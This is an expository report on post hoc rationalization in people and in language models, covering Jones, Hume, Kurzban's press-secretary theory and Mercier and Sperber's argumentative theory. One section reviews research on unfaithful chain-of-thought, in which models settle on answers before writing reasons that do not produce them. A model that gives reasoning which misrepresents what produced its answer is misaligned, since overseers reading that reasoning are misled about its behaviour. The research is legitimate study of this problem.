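# Post Hoc Rationalization: Whether Stated Reasons Produce Conclusions or Defend Them

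## Two questions to ask of a stated reason

Post hoc rationalization is giving reasons for a conclusion that something else had already determined. A voter who rejects a candidate because of their face and then cites their tax plan is rationalizing. Psychologists and philosophers have studied this in people for more than a century. More recently, computer scientists have looked for something like it in language models, the programs behind chatbots, which often write out their reasoning before they answer.

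Anyone who hears a reason for a conclusion can ask whether the reason produced the conclusion and whether it supports the conclusion. People tend to confuse these questions, and to treat a reason as worthless once they learn that it came to mind after the conclusion. In this report, a stated reason is whatever a person or model gives in support of a conclusion, and the operative cause is whatever produced the conclusion, whether or not anyone mentions it.

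Theorists disagree about why people rationalize. The main accounts are Robert Kurzban's comparison of the conscious mind to a press secretary, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory of reasoning, Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model of moral judgment, and Fiery Cushman's proposal that rationalizing is useful to the person who does it.

### The word, and an older idea

The term "rationalisation" comes from Ernest Jones, a young British physician and follower of Sigmund Freud. He read a paper called "Rationalisation in Everyday Life" to the first psychoanalytic congress, at Salzburg in April 1908, and reprinted it in *Papers on Psycho-Analysis* (Jones, 1913). He argued that everyone feels a need to give a connected, logical account of himself, and that when an act might look irrational he supplies a false explanation with "a plausible ring of rationality". The need varies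 in strength. A man asked why he wears a tie finds the question silly, and if he humours the questioner he says that it keeps him warm. Jones first proposed "evasions" for explanations meant mainly for oneself and "rationalisations" for those meant mainly for others, then decided to use "rationalisation" for both. Freud called it "an indispensable term" in *To Ernest Jones on the occasion of his fiftieth birthday* (Freud, 1929).

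In one of Jones's examples, physicians had for centuries treated hysteria with valerian and asafoetida, on the theory that the womb caused the disease by wandering about the body and that a foul smell would drive it back into place. The theory had been discredited by 1908, but by Jones's account most patients still got the drugs. Teachers of neurology needed a reason to give their students, so they now explained that the drugs were "antispasmodics". Jones attributed the practice to tradition.

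The idea that something else directs reason is older than psychology. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He argued that reasoning discovers what causes what, but that such a discovery moves only people who already want or fear something. It can still change what they do. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it when he learns of his mistake. Hume's claim is therefore about where the impulse to act comes from, and it allows reasoning to come before an act and alter it. Readers commonly take him to mean, more broadly, that reason is powerless, and Millican (2023), in *Hume*, gives the line as the most notorious example of an aphorism that people remember while overlooking the subtleties. The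 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy* shows that scholars still argue over his exact meaning.

### Cause and support

Philosophers of action draw the same distinction with the terms "motivating" and "normative". A motivating reason is one a person acts on, and a normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the act. Jonathan Dancy, whose view features prominently in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, holds that there is a single notion of a reason, which people use to answer two questions. If a government taxes sugary drinks, the prospect of less child obesity may be a good reason for the tax, and it may also be the government's reason. If ministers instead brought in the tax because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, the obesity argument is just as good, even though it wasn't their reason for acting.

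A reason can support a conclusion without having caused it, and there may be nothing wrong with that. A neurologist might watch a man walk from the door to the chair and know at once that he has Parkinson's disease. She then examines him and writes in his notes that he moves slowly, that his hand trembles at rest and that his arm is stiff when she bends it. All three are textbook signs, but she can't have used the stiffness to recognize the disease, because she hadn't touched him yet. Neurologists call the quick step *Augenblickdiagnose*, diagnosis in the blink of an eye. The article *Augenblickdiagnose in neurology* collects features so distinctive that they should bring a diagnosis to mind immediately, but it says that a precise diagnosis still requires a full history and examination.

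With two less experienced colleagues added, the example covers all four combinations.

| | The stated reason supports the diagnosis | The stated reason does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **It produced the diagnosis** | A junior doctor with no hunch examines the man, finds slowness, tremor at rest and stiffness, and concludes from them that he has Parkinson's disease. | A student sees the man's hand shake as he reaches for a cup and concludes from that alone that he has Parkinson's disease. Shaking during movement is more typical of other disorders. |
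| **It did not produce the diagnosis** | The neurologist recognises the disease at the door, then finds and cites the same signs as the junior doctor. | The neurologist recognises the disease at the door and, when the student asks why, mentions the hand that shook at the cup, which she noticed only later. |

The junior doctor and the neurologist write the same notes, so a colleague who reads them has the same grounds for the diagnosis either way, and would be foolish to discount the neurologist's notes because she had made up her mind early. The operative cause matters instead for predicting and correcting the person. Explaining that the wrong kind of tremor proves little should change the junior doctor's mind, but it won't change the neurologist's, because she never based her diagnosis on the tremor.

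The neurologist may not be able to say what her diagnosis did rest on. *Neural basis of nonanalytical reasoning expertise during clinical evaluation* sets out a theory that experts recognize a disease immediately and largely subconsciously, and that this recognition is difficult or perhaps impossible for them to describe. *Transforming clinical reasoning* explains that a few salient cues can trigger it, and the man's slowness may well have been one of them. If so, the neurologist names a real cause of her diagnosis when she cites slowness, but she has no way to check that she is right.

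The examination can also matter to a diagnosis it did not produce. If she would have dropped the idea of Parkinson's had she found no slowness or stiffness, those signs now help sustain it. Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reasons for which a person holds it the basing relation, and many accept that a reason acquired later can play this role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* compares the way such a reason sustains a belief to a rope holding up a hanging plant. A reason that played no part in producing a conclusion may therefore still determine whether the person would give it up.

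In 1971 Keith Lehrer devised a case in which a man has a good reason for his belief, but the reason neither produced the belief nor sustains it. A superstitious lawyer believes that his client, who has committed seven murders, is innocent of an eighth because the cards say so. He goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that shows the client is innocent. But like everyone else, he badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found, and only his faith in the cards, not the reasoning, can overcome that wish. Lehrer thought that the reasoning could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing, because he thought that a man who fixes his belief solely by the cards neither knows that his client is innocent nor is justified in believing it. They disagree about the lawyer's belief, but the reasoning is sound on either view, and a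 jury that heard it should acquit.

### Intuition, reasoning and their neighbours

An intuition, like the neurologist's at the door, is a judgment that comes to mind without the person being aware of the steps that led to it. Reasoning is the slower, conscious activity of attending to considerations and drawing a conclusion from them. Many psychologists attribute the two to separate systems, one automatic and the other under the person's control. We can't tell whether a judgment is good just from knowing that it is intuitive. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* points to research in which the automatic system sometimes reaches highly accurate decisions from little information.

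Confabulation is a sincere but false account of why one did or chose something. It concerns the speaker's own history, so a person can rationalize without confabulating. The neurologist is right when she says "He has these three signs", but "I knew it from the stiffness" is a false account of how she knew. She is confabulating if she believes that account and lying if she knows it is false.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered toward a conclusion that the reasoner already favours, and one of Jones's examples shows how close it can be to rationalization. A young man from a Baptist family decides that he should not hold a belief merely because his friends do, so he begins what he considers a dispassionate study of the evidence. He ends up a Baptist. Jones was sure that the man believed because his father did and had only been looking for a pretext. Jones may be right, but the search could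 have been both biased and genuine. If the man had found no argument he could accept, he might have stayed undecided. In that case, his arguments helped produce his belief, and he was a motivated reasoner who had not yet settled on a conclusion when he began. Jones does not give the facts needed to decide between these readings. The neurologist has no stake in whether the man she diagnosed has Parkinson's disease, yet she still reached her conclusion before her reasons.

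### Three causal pictures

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes problem-solving with three letters, which apply to people as well as machines. Z is the question and anything that comes with it, such as a suggestion from the person asking. X is the stated reasoning, and Y is the conclusion. An arrow from one letter to another means that the first directly affects the second.

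- **Z → X → Y**, the chain. The question prompts the reasoning, and the reasoning produces the conclusion. The junior doctor works this way.
- **Z → Y → X**, conclusion first. The question prompts a conclusion, which then prompts a search for reasons. The neurologist tests for stiffness because she has already thought of Parkinson's disease.
- **X ← Z → Y**, common cause. The question prompts the reasoning and the conclusion separately. A schoolchild who has memorised that seven eights are fifty-six, and has also memorised the working that the teacher likes to see, can write down both without using either to get the other.

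Y here means settling on the conclusion, not announcing it. The junior doctor may announce the diagnosis first and give the reasons afterwards, but those reasons still produced it.

To tell the chain from the other two pictures, an experimenter keeps Z fixed and replaces X. In the chain the conclusion depends on X, so a suitably different X should bring a different Y. In the other two pictures no arrow runs from X to Y, and the conclusion stays as it was. Bao and colleagues measure the result as an average treatment effect:

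ATE = E(Y | Z, do(X)) − E(Y | Z)

The expression do(X) means that the experimenter sets the reasoning instead of letting it arise by itself. E(Y) is an average over many problems, here the share of correct answers. An effect of zero is evidence against the claim that the chain of reasoning produced the answers.

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, applied the test to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, by putting random content into its written steps. Its accuracy fell only from 0.998 to 0.994 on addition problems, but from 0.816 to 0.040 on multiplication. They also ran the companion test, in which the written steps stay fixed and the question changes, by adding a remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong number. Accuracy on addition fell to 0.826, while accuracy on multiplication did not fall. The model therefore relied on its written steps for multiplication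 but hardly at all for addition. Jones's valerian example has the form of the first test, because the explanation changed while the complaint and the prescription stayed the same.

Replacing the stated reason X cannot show whether the conclusion produced the reason or a common cause produced both, because the conclusion would stay the same in either case. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to change the conclusion and see whether the reasons change. If people then give new reasons that suit the new conclusion, their reasons depended on it, since reasons that only shared a cause with the conclusion would stay the same.

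If a conclusion stays the same when reason X is removed, X may still have contributed to it. A person with two sufficient reasons for a belief will keep it after losing one of them, so the test shows only that X was not necessary. A conclusion can also depend partly on the reasoning and partly on a direct route from the question. Fu and colleagues think that a language model's behaviour is most likely a mixture of reasoning and explaining.

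### When a language model writes the reasons

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, and each piece can depend on everything before it. Its chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer. As it processes text, it also computes a great many numbers, called activations, that don't appear in its output but that researchers can record.

"Post hoc" here means that the model settled on an answer internally before it wrote the reasoning, even though the reasoning comes first on the page. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the phrase this way. It reports that a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from the model's activations, could predict the answer before the chain of thought began.

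In one setting, the conclusion literally comes first. Developers who want to train a model on worked solutions often have only questions and final answers, so they show both to a model and have it write the reasoning in between. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) treats this reasoning as rationalization and identifies a practical problem, since a model trained on it will later have to reason without being shown the answer.

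Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what produced the answer. It belongs to the question of cause. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, give it a strict form, in which the question may influence the answer only through the written reasoning:

p(y | z, x) = p(y | x)

In other words, once you know the reasoning, also knowing the question doesn't help you predict the answer, because the question affects the answer only through the reasoning. Reasoning that is full of mistakes and leads to a wrong answer can still fully satisfy this definition.

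*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives grounds for distinguishing post hoc reasoning from unfaithfulness. Researchers often treat one sign of post hoc reasoning, that a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, as a sign of unfaithfulness too. In the paper's experiments, these unchanged answers occurred mostly on questions where the model had a strong initial belief, whereas unfaithfulness was more likely where that belief was weak.

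A careful reader can answer the question of support without access to activations. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) prints a chain of thought for a multiple-choice question about what a student should measure. It begins with a recommendation to measure the type of soil, which is not among the options. It then describes every option as unrelated to the question, but ends with one of them as the answer.

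## Theory: Kurzban's press secretary in a modular mind

The psychologist Robert Kurzban thinks people often give false reasons for what they do because the parts of the mind that explain a decision had little to do with making it. He and Athena Aktipis set out the idea in the 2007 paper *Modularity and the Social Mind*, and he expanded it in a popular book, *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2010). In the book he compares the mind to a government in which our conscious selves are more like the press secretary than the president. The press secretary explains to reporters what other people have decided, sometimes without having been in the room. Most of us picture our conscious selves as the president, who hears the advice and then decides.

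### Minds made of modules

A module is a specialized mental mechanism that may lack access to what other mechanisms represent. The philosopher Jerry Fodor explains the idea with the Müller-Lyer illusion in his London Review of Books review of Kurzban's *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2011), though most of the review attacks Kurzban. In the illusion, two lines are the same length, but the one with arrow tails at its ends looks longer than the one with arrowheads, even after a person measures them and finds that they are equal. The mechanism that estimates length evidently doesn't use what the person has just learned. Psychologists call a mechanism encapsulated when information held elsewhere in the mind cannot reach it.

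An encapsulated mechanism may still change with experience. Charles Lindholm pointed out in a letter to the magazine that the physician W. H. R. Rivers tried optical illusions on Melanesian people during an 1898 expedition to the Torres Straits and found that the Müller-Lyer lines fooled them less often than they fooled Europeans. One later explanation is that Europeans live among right-angled corners. Years of looking at buildings may therefore alter the mechanism, even though briefly measuring the lines with a ruler does not.

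Fodor accepts that much of perception works through modules. Many evolutionary psychologists, including Kurzban, think nearly everything the mind does works this way, a view known as massive modularity. They argue that natural selection solves particular problems, and that a good solution to one is rarely a good solution to another. A fish benefits from a mechanism for judging depth, and a bird from one for steering by the stars. On this view, choosing a mate and keeping track of favours also need their own mechanisms.

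If these mechanisms exchange little information, two of them can hold contradictory information indefinitely. Only some mechanisms are connected to speech, as Cechvala (2011) explains in an article about Kurzban's book. When someone asks a man why he did something, the mechanisms that produce his answer may have no information about what caused his action. They produce an answer anyway, much as the speaking half of the brain does in split-brain patients, whose hemispheres surgeons have disconnected.

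Kurzban guesses that the conscious modules do relatively little of the mind's work. He compares this to vision, where turning the light on the retina into a scene takes an enormous amount of computation, and we experience only the scene. Decisions may likewise reach consciousness already made. He also admits that nobody really knows what function consciousness has, if any.

### What a press secretary is for

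Kurzban and Aktipis use the term "social cognitive interface" for the mechanisms that manage what other people believe about one's traits, abilities and prospects. The evolutionary argument for it rests on competition for friends, mates and places in groups. People prefer allies who are healthy, capable and loyal, but have trouble judging these qualities from outside. Anyone who could make others judge them more favourably would have gained by it, so natural selection should have favoured speech that makes the best impression listeners will accept, and that is accurate only as far as accuracy helps. Kurzban calls the result a "Machiavellian spin doctor", a phrase Mather and Hurst (2010) borrowed for the title of their review, *And a Machiavellian Spin Doctor Shall Lead Them*.

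A press secretary can sometimes do her job better by knowing less. If nobody has told her about a secret raid, she can deny it on television with a clear conscience, and reporters cannot trick her into revealing it. The mental equivalent is strategic ignorance. Kurzban's examples include people who would rather not find out whether they have a serious, untreatable disease. He argues that the knowledge could not help them, and that they might lose friends if others found out, since a dying person has little time left to return a favour. This example gives his theory less support than it seems to, because friends often rally round someone who is dying, and a person may avoid the test simply because bad news is frightening.

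An uninformed press secretary who sincerely gives false reasons for the government's actions is confabulating on its behalf. But press secretaries also tell the truth. If a government built a bridge to shorten journeys, its press secretary may say so because a minister told her or because the reason is obvious. Kurzban's account gives us reason to doubt that a speaker knows what caused an action, but not to doubt the claim offered as a reason, such as that the bridge shortens journeys.

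### How hypocrisy follows

In his short essay *Hypocrisy*, Kurzban asks the reader to imagine an organism in which one central system produces both words and actions. The organism would do as it said, because both would have the same cause. Human words and actions have several causes, so over time some of them are bound to conflict. Kurzban writes that we should still hold hypocrites accountable, but that they shouldn't surprise us.

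This leaves open why moral words and moral conduct should have separate causes. In *Mysteries of morality*, DeScioli and Kurzban (2009) argue that the causes are separate because judging and acting are different problems. They treat wrongdoing as a game with three players: an actor, a victim and an onlooker. Onlookers are common. In US crime statistics for 1993 to 1999, third parties were present at 72% of assaults, and roughly half became involved. The actor decides beforehand what to do, knows his own intentions and needs to hide any wrongdoing. The onlooker judges afterwards and has to find out what happened, guess at the actor's intentions, and consider whether others will believe an accusation and whether the accused will retaliate. Because these tasks call for different computations, DeScioli and Kurzban infer that different mechanisms perform them, conscience for acting and condemnation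 for judging. They compare the pair to speaking and understanding speech, which use different organs and brain systems.

Conscience is also only one influence on conduct, along with hunger, affection, fear and others. Cechvala's article gives the example of someone who opposes factory farms but eats fast food. At lunch, she might tell a colleague that he was wrong to buy a ham sandwich because the pork came from a factory farm. Her condemnation mechanisms have judged his action without requiring any change to her own lunch. On the way home she is hungry, smells frying and buys a cheeseburger. The mechanisms behind that choice responded to hunger, smell and price. Her verdict on the sandwich either never reached them or had too little influence. When a friend asks how she can eat the cheeseburger, she sincerely answers that she had no time to cook.

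Lack of time can't explain why she chose beef, though, because the same counter sells a bean burger that takes no longer. When her friend points this out, she keeps eating the cheeseburger and says that one burger makes no difference to how farmers treat their animals. She has changed her reason but not her conduct, like the doctors in Jones's example who went on prescribing valerian. The second reason may be sound, but if it is, it also applies to her colleague's ham sandwich, and she was wrong to criticize her colleague for it.

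Separate mechanisms can still influence each other. DeScioli and Kurzban suggest that conscience evolved partly to protect people from punishment by onlookers. If so, it should respond to what onlookers condemn, and the woman should be more likely to order the bean burger when her colleague is standing behind her. They cite work by the psychologist Daniel Batson on experiments that control for other motives, such as concern for reputation. These experiments show surprisingly little evidence that moral judgment motivates people to behave morally, and it often motivates them to try to appear moral instead. This fits Kurzban's theory, but it also fits a person with a unified mind who cares mainly about her reputation.

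The argument infers the structure of the mind from the functions of its parts, but the function of condemnation is uncertain. DeScioli and Kurzban count it among the mysteries their title refers to. In a talk covered by Zócalo Public Square's *You Are A Hypocrite*, Kurzban said of other people's morals, "We don't know why people care so much". Researchers can list the tasks an onlooker faces without knowing what the onlooker gains from them, but such a list is weaker evidence of which mental structures evolved.

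The theory also leaves some doubt about whether hypocrisy is an accident or a strategy. In his post *The Accidental Hypocrite*, the economist Robin Hanson reads Kurzban as saying that it is accidental, because we should not expect the modules for criticizing others and for choosing our own actions to be coordinated. If so, we would expect people to forbid themselves what they allow in others about as often as the reverse. If hypocrisy mostly favours the hypocrite, poor coordination can't fully explain it, and the mechanisms that manage reputation would have to account for the rest.

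### Strategic error and the quarrel over self-deception

Kurzban argues that false beliefs, like ignorance, can benefit a person through their effect on other people. He calls this being "strategically wrong". An average salesman who believes he is brilliant will tell his employer so with conviction, and the employer may promote him. Kurzban and Aktipis hold that plausibility limits such errors. A man gains nothing by believing he is six feet tall when everyone can see that he is five foot six, and the salesman's employer can look up his sales. These errors should therefore be most common in beliefs that are hard to check, such as those about one's own loyalty or promise.

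False beliefs can also hurt the person who acts on them. Someone who overrates his swimming, for example, may drown. In a modular mind, one module can hold the inflated estimate he gives in conversation while another holds a more accurate one that keeps him out of the water.

The social benefit of overconfidence matters to the argument because listeners respond to a person's estimate of their chances, whereas the other benefits don't require a false belief. If overconfidence merely made people try harder, natural selection could have got the same result by making them willing to act when success was less likely, while leaving their estimate accurate.

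The biologist Robert Trivers had proposed something similar in 1976, in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. He argued that where animals deceive one another, selection favours those that spot deception, which in turn favours deceivers who are unaware of their own deceit, since awareness might give them away. He and the psychologist William von Hippel later developed the idea in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), arguing that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. A man who believes his own story shows none of the signs of conscious lying. He also avoids the mental effort of lying, and others may punish him less if the truth comes out. To explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived, von Hippel and Trivers divide the mind, for example into conscious and unconscious memories.

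In *Two problems with “self-deception”*, a commentary on their article, Kurzban (2011) agrees that being wrong can be an advantage but objects to both “self” and “deception”. If one module represents the truth and another a falsehood, no single self believes both, and the paradox disappears. There may also be no deception. The salesman may be using a flattering estimate just because better information never reached the mechanisms that produce his speech, as a press secretary can be wrong about a raid without anyone having lied to her.

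Much of this dispute is about vocabulary. Both sides expect people to make sincere false claims in their own favour, and both views are consistent with debaters coming to believe the side the organizers assigned them. Kurzban's term "strategically wrong" has the advantage of covering the salesman even if he never formed an accurate view of his talent. Self-deception, strictly speaking, requires an accurate representation as well as a false one.

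### Fodor's objections

Kurzban explains how contradictory beliefs can survive in one mind by placing them in separate modules. Fodor objects that this would keep compatible beliefs apart as well, yet a person who believes P and believes Q will usually also believe P&Q. For example, a woman who believes that the shop closes at six and that it is now half past six will usually conclude that she is too late. If those beliefs were in separate modules with no connection between them, she would keep walking to a closed shop. Fodor concludes that the mind needs an executive, by which he means an organ that draws inferences from separate beliefs. Without one, he argues, we can't explain why people so often reason well and succeed when a lot is at stake.

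Kurzban had anticipated part of this. His book quotes an earlier remark of Fodor's that if a community of computers lives in his head, somebody had better be in charge, "and, by God, it had better be me". Kurzban replies that he doesn't know what Fodor means by "somebody", "in charge" or "me". Fodor gives these words a meaning in his review, where the executive is whatever puts P together with Q. But a mechanism that combines beliefs need not be a self or be in charge of anything else, and a modular mind could contain one. Kurzban can't allow a mechanism that combines all of a person's beliefs, because it would also expose the contradictions among them. People combine some of their beliefs and not others, so Fodor has to explain how the hypocrite keeps contradictory beliefs apart, and Kurzban has to explain how the woman who stays home from the shop puts hers together.

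Fodor's other main objection concerns context. A person may like wine but not at breakfast, and coffee but not while drinking tea. By Fodor's account, Kurzban argues that a mind that consulted a list of its preferences would need an entry for every such combination, and that modules that switch on and off would be simpler. Fodor calls this a bookkeeping error, because every entry on the list would then need its own module. The objection is strong against a separate module for coffee in the morning, but weak against a module that works like a thermostat, which applies one rule at any temperature. However, a unified mind could also use such rules, so context-dependent preferences are no evidence for modules.

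### What counts as a module, and what would count as evidence

Part of the dispute over modularity comes from different definitions of "module." Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in cognition*, complain that critics attack modern views as though those views relied on Fodor's original definition, in which encapsulation is central. They prefer a broader definition that counts any mechanism specialized for a function as a module, however much information it can get from the rest of the mind.

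The psychologists David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz think their fellow evolutionary psychologists should abandon the word "modularity." In their view, Fodor and evolutionary psychologists describe the mind at different levels. Fodor's level includes a person who has beliefs and can't make the Müller-Lyer lines look equal however hard she tries, and his modules are the processes she can't control. The other level contains only mechanisms, including those that make up her deliberate reasoning, and they all have functions. At that level, calling the mind massively modular means little more than that it has parts with functions.

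The broader definition protects Kurzban from some of Fodor's criticism, but it weakens the case for a press secretary. A firm's sales and accounts departments can have different functions and still share every file. Similarly, mechanisms that specialize in talking to other people might have full information about why the speaker acted. The press-secretary account requires that they lack some of this information, and specialization alone doesn't show that they do.

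Much of the behaviour the account explains has other explanations. Times Higher Education's review of *Why Everyone (Else) is a Hypocrite* describes a puzzle Kurzban takes from the economist Steven Landsburg, who wondered why people lock the refrigerator at night when they could just decide not to snack. Kurzban answers that the modules in charge of snacking can become more impatient than those concerned with health. But a person without competing modules who knows that she overvalues immediate pleasures would also lock the refrigerator.

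Mather and Hurst apply the theory to an experiment in which men who had crossed a frightening bridge attributed their pounding hearts to the attractive woman running the study. They suggest that a module for reproduction took priority over a module for detecting danger and masked its activity. If the men had instead mistaken attraction for fear, one could just as easily say that the danger module had taken priority, so the actual result gives this explanation little support.

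The account makes clearer predictions about what happens when people are rewarded for accuracy. Someone who knows why she acted but would rather not admit it should give the real reason once the reward is large enough. If the information never reached the mechanisms that produce her speech, she should keep giving the wrong reason however large the reward, just as the line with the tails still looks longer after she has measured it. That result would show a lack of access, which could be an ordinary limit on self-knowledge. To show that the ignorance is strategic, researchers would also have to find it mainly where the truth would embarrass the speaker. If it is strategic, people should be much better at explaining why they chose a brand of jam than why they broke a promise.

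## Theory: reasoning evolved for argument

Kurzban's press secretary succeeds only if reporters believe her, and reporters have good reason to be wary. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber start from that wariness and argue that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others with arguments and to judge the arguments others make. They developed the theory in a book, *The Enigma of Reason* (2017).

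*Précis of The Enigma of Reason* (Mercier and Sperber, 2019) describes the puzzle behind its title. If reasoning simply helped people reach better beliefs and decisions, we might expect many species to have evolved it, but only humans have. We might also expect it to work well, but people often fail simple logic problems, and when they think over a mistaken intuition, they tend to rationalize it instead of correcting it. Mercier and Sperber conclude that psychologists have misjudged what reasoning is for.

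Mercier and Sperber define the function of a trait as the effect that explains why it evolved and persisted. A trait can have several functions. Human feet let us both walk and run, but we set the whole sole on the ground, which suits walking better, so walking is probably their main function. Similarly, Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning sometimes corrects mistakes, but think its particular strengths and weaknesses suit arguing best.

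### Why listeners want reasons

Communication lasts only if both sides gain from it, because listeners would do better to ignore speakers who keep misleading them. A few signals guarantee their own truth. For example, only a strong stag can grow large antlers, and nobody who says "I am not mute" can be lying. But most of what people tell each other has no such guarantee. A man who says there are ripe berries over the hill may be mistaken, or may want the listener out of the way.

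Listeners protect themselves through epistemic vigilance, a set of mental mechanisms for assessing speakers and what they say. Some of these mechanisms adjust trust to a speaker's competence and goodwill, and children as young as three show the beginnings of this. Other mechanisms check whether a message fits what the listener already believes.

Vigilance also has a drawback, since a listener who rejects whatever conflicts with her beliefs will miss the chance to correct them. A speaker who expects her to doubt him can point to his authority, for example by mentioning that he is a doctor. If he has none, he can start from something she already accepts and show that his claim follows from it. The man might remind her that all morning she has watched berry-eating birds fly over the hill and not come back. She can now judge his claim without relying on his honesty. The argument benefits them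 both, since he can influence her with information she would otherwise have refused.

The man may believe the berries are there because he saw them, and mention the birds because she saw those too. His stated reason then didn't produce his own belief, but if it persuades her, it produces hers. Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Replies to Critics*, hold that the reasons people produce generally play no part in how they reached their conclusions. They consider this normal, because on their theory reasons are mainly for other people.

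### Intuitions about reasons

Mercier and Sperber distinguish inferences from arguments. An inference is any process that forms a new belief from what the mind already represents, usually without awareness of the steps. An argument sets out premises and a conclusion. A woman who smells sour milk and puts it down has made an inference. If she tells her son not to drink the milk because it smells bad, she has given him an argument. Mercier (2012) uses this example in *Some Clarifications About the Argumentative Theory of Reasoning* to explain how people judge arguments. The son finds her argument convincing because of the same intuition that would have stopped him from drinking the milk if he had smelled it.

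On this account, reasoning is itself an intuitive module, which produces intuitions about whether one thing is a good reason for another. Most people who consider Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" find it convincing, although philosophers still dispute what makes it a good argument. We can build a long argument consciously and with effort, but we judge each link in it by intuition. Because there can be reasons for any sort of conclusion, a module that deals only with reasons can still help people think about anything.

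Psychologists who separate automatic from controlled thinking usually call the two System 1 and System 2. They assign reasoning to System 2, which they describe as slow, effortful and able to correct System 1's mistakes. Mercier disputes this division. Searching a crowd for a friend is slow and effortful, but it relies on face recognition, a typical System 1 mechanism. People in an argument generally find and judge reasons quickly and without effort. The two views also differ over rationalization. If the purpose of reasoning is to correct intuitions, a person who uses it to defend a mistaken one is misusing it. Mercier and Sperber think she is using it normally, though perhaps with no one there to argue back.

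### Biased speakers and fair listeners

The theory predicts that people will behave differently when producing arguments than when judging other people's. A speaker who wants to persuade has little use for arguments against his own claim, so he should show myside bias, the tendency to find arguments mostly for one's own position. He should have no trouble finding arguments against a claim he rejects. Mercier and Sperber cite an experiment in which mock jurors chose a verdict and then heard an alternative. Nearly all of them could argue against the alternative.

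The theory also predicts that speakers will be lazy about evaluating their own reasons. The best argument depends on what the listener will object to, and since that is hard to guess, it takes less effort to offer the first reason that comes to mind and wait for the reply. A child who grabs his sister's toy "because I want it" soon learns from her reaction that he needs a better reason.

A listener should be fair, because if she dismissed every argument against her beliefs, she would lose the benefit of hearing arguments. She should also be demanding, or bad arguments would fool her. Dividing the search for arguments between people who disagree also saves work. *What is the Function of Reasoning?* (Dogramaci 2020) quotes a passage from the 2017 book about two engineers who must agree on a design for a bridge. Ella prefers a suspension bridge and Dick a cantilever. If each argues for one design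 and against the other, each has to find only half as many arguments as an engineer who researches both designs thoroughly.

It follows that people should reason better in groups than alone, provided that they disagree and share an interest in the right answer. People who already agree should talk each other into more extreme views. In their *Replies*, Mercier and Sperber discuss an apparent exception, twelve Quakers who campaigned against slavery in Britain. Although they agreed about slavery, they did not talk each other into demanding immediate emancipation, which was unrealistic at the time, and settled on ending the British slave trade instead. Mercier and Sperber suggest that the Quakers shared a goal but disagreed about how to reach it. This is plausible, but most groups agree about some things and disagree about others, so the prediction is useful only if one can say beforehand which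 will matter.

The claim that listeners judge fairly is the most disputed part of the asymmetry. In a 1979 experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, students heard arguments for requiring all final-year students to take a general exam. Some heard strong arguments, such as data showing that graduate schools preferred applicants who had passed one. Others heard weak ones, such as a graduate student's remark that undergraduates should take such exams because graduate students must. Students who would have to take the exam found the strong arguments much more persuasive. They had reason to dislike the proposal, so the result is good evidence that people can judge unwelcome arguments on their merits.

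In 1979, Charles Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters crime. The studies used almost identical methods but reached opposite conclusions. Participants consistently thought the study they disagreed with was much worse. Mercier and Sperber argue that these people already had an opinion to defend, so they were mostly producing counterarguments rather than evaluating the studies. Mercier adds that someone with a strong commitment may reject an argument without reasoning about it, to avoid looking like someone who is often wrong or keeps changing her mind.

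Either explanation may be right, but together they make the claim hard to test, because one can attribute any bias in a listener to something other than evaluation. Accepting them also weakens the claim considerably, because arguments are most useful for persuading people who disagree, and those people are the most likely to have an opinion to defend. In other experiments, which Mercier and Sperber describe as preliminary, people judged equally strong arguments alike whether the source was highly trusted or highly distrusted. This shows that people can be fair to a speaker they distrust, which may be easier than being fair to a conclusion they dislike. Mercier and Sperber accept that their theory would be in trouble if people were deeply biased against reasons that challenge them.

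### Justifying oneself

The 2017 book added a second function, justifying oneself to others. Mercier and Sperber, like Kurzban, start from people's need for a good reputation. People's actions can often be interpreted in several ways, so they have an incentive to explain themselves, and others have an incentive to check their explanations. Mercier and Sperber now call their theory "interactionist" because it covers justification as well as argument. The same reason can both justify and persuade. A woman who justifies leaving a party early by saying that the last train goes at eleven may also persuade a friend to leave with her.

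An experiment by Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno (2008), which Mercier and Sperber discuss in their first paper, shows such reasoning. Participants could give themselves a short, enjoyable task and leave a long, hard one to somebody else, or let a computer assign the tasks at random. Those who took the easy task judged this fairer than did the people who got the hard one. The difference disappeared when participants had to judge fairness while their minds were busy with something else. Those who took the easy task seem to have recognized that this was unfair, and to have needed time to reason before they could excuse it.

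According to the 2017 book, people choose justifications more for how well they justify than for how accurately they describe the speaker's motives. Dogramaci sees no reason for listeners to use such justifications in deciding whom to trust if the speaker may have made up the motives. He also thinks explaining reason-giving by its effect on reputation is like explaining sleep by saying it lets us rest, because it leaves out how the effect helps anyone survive or reproduce.

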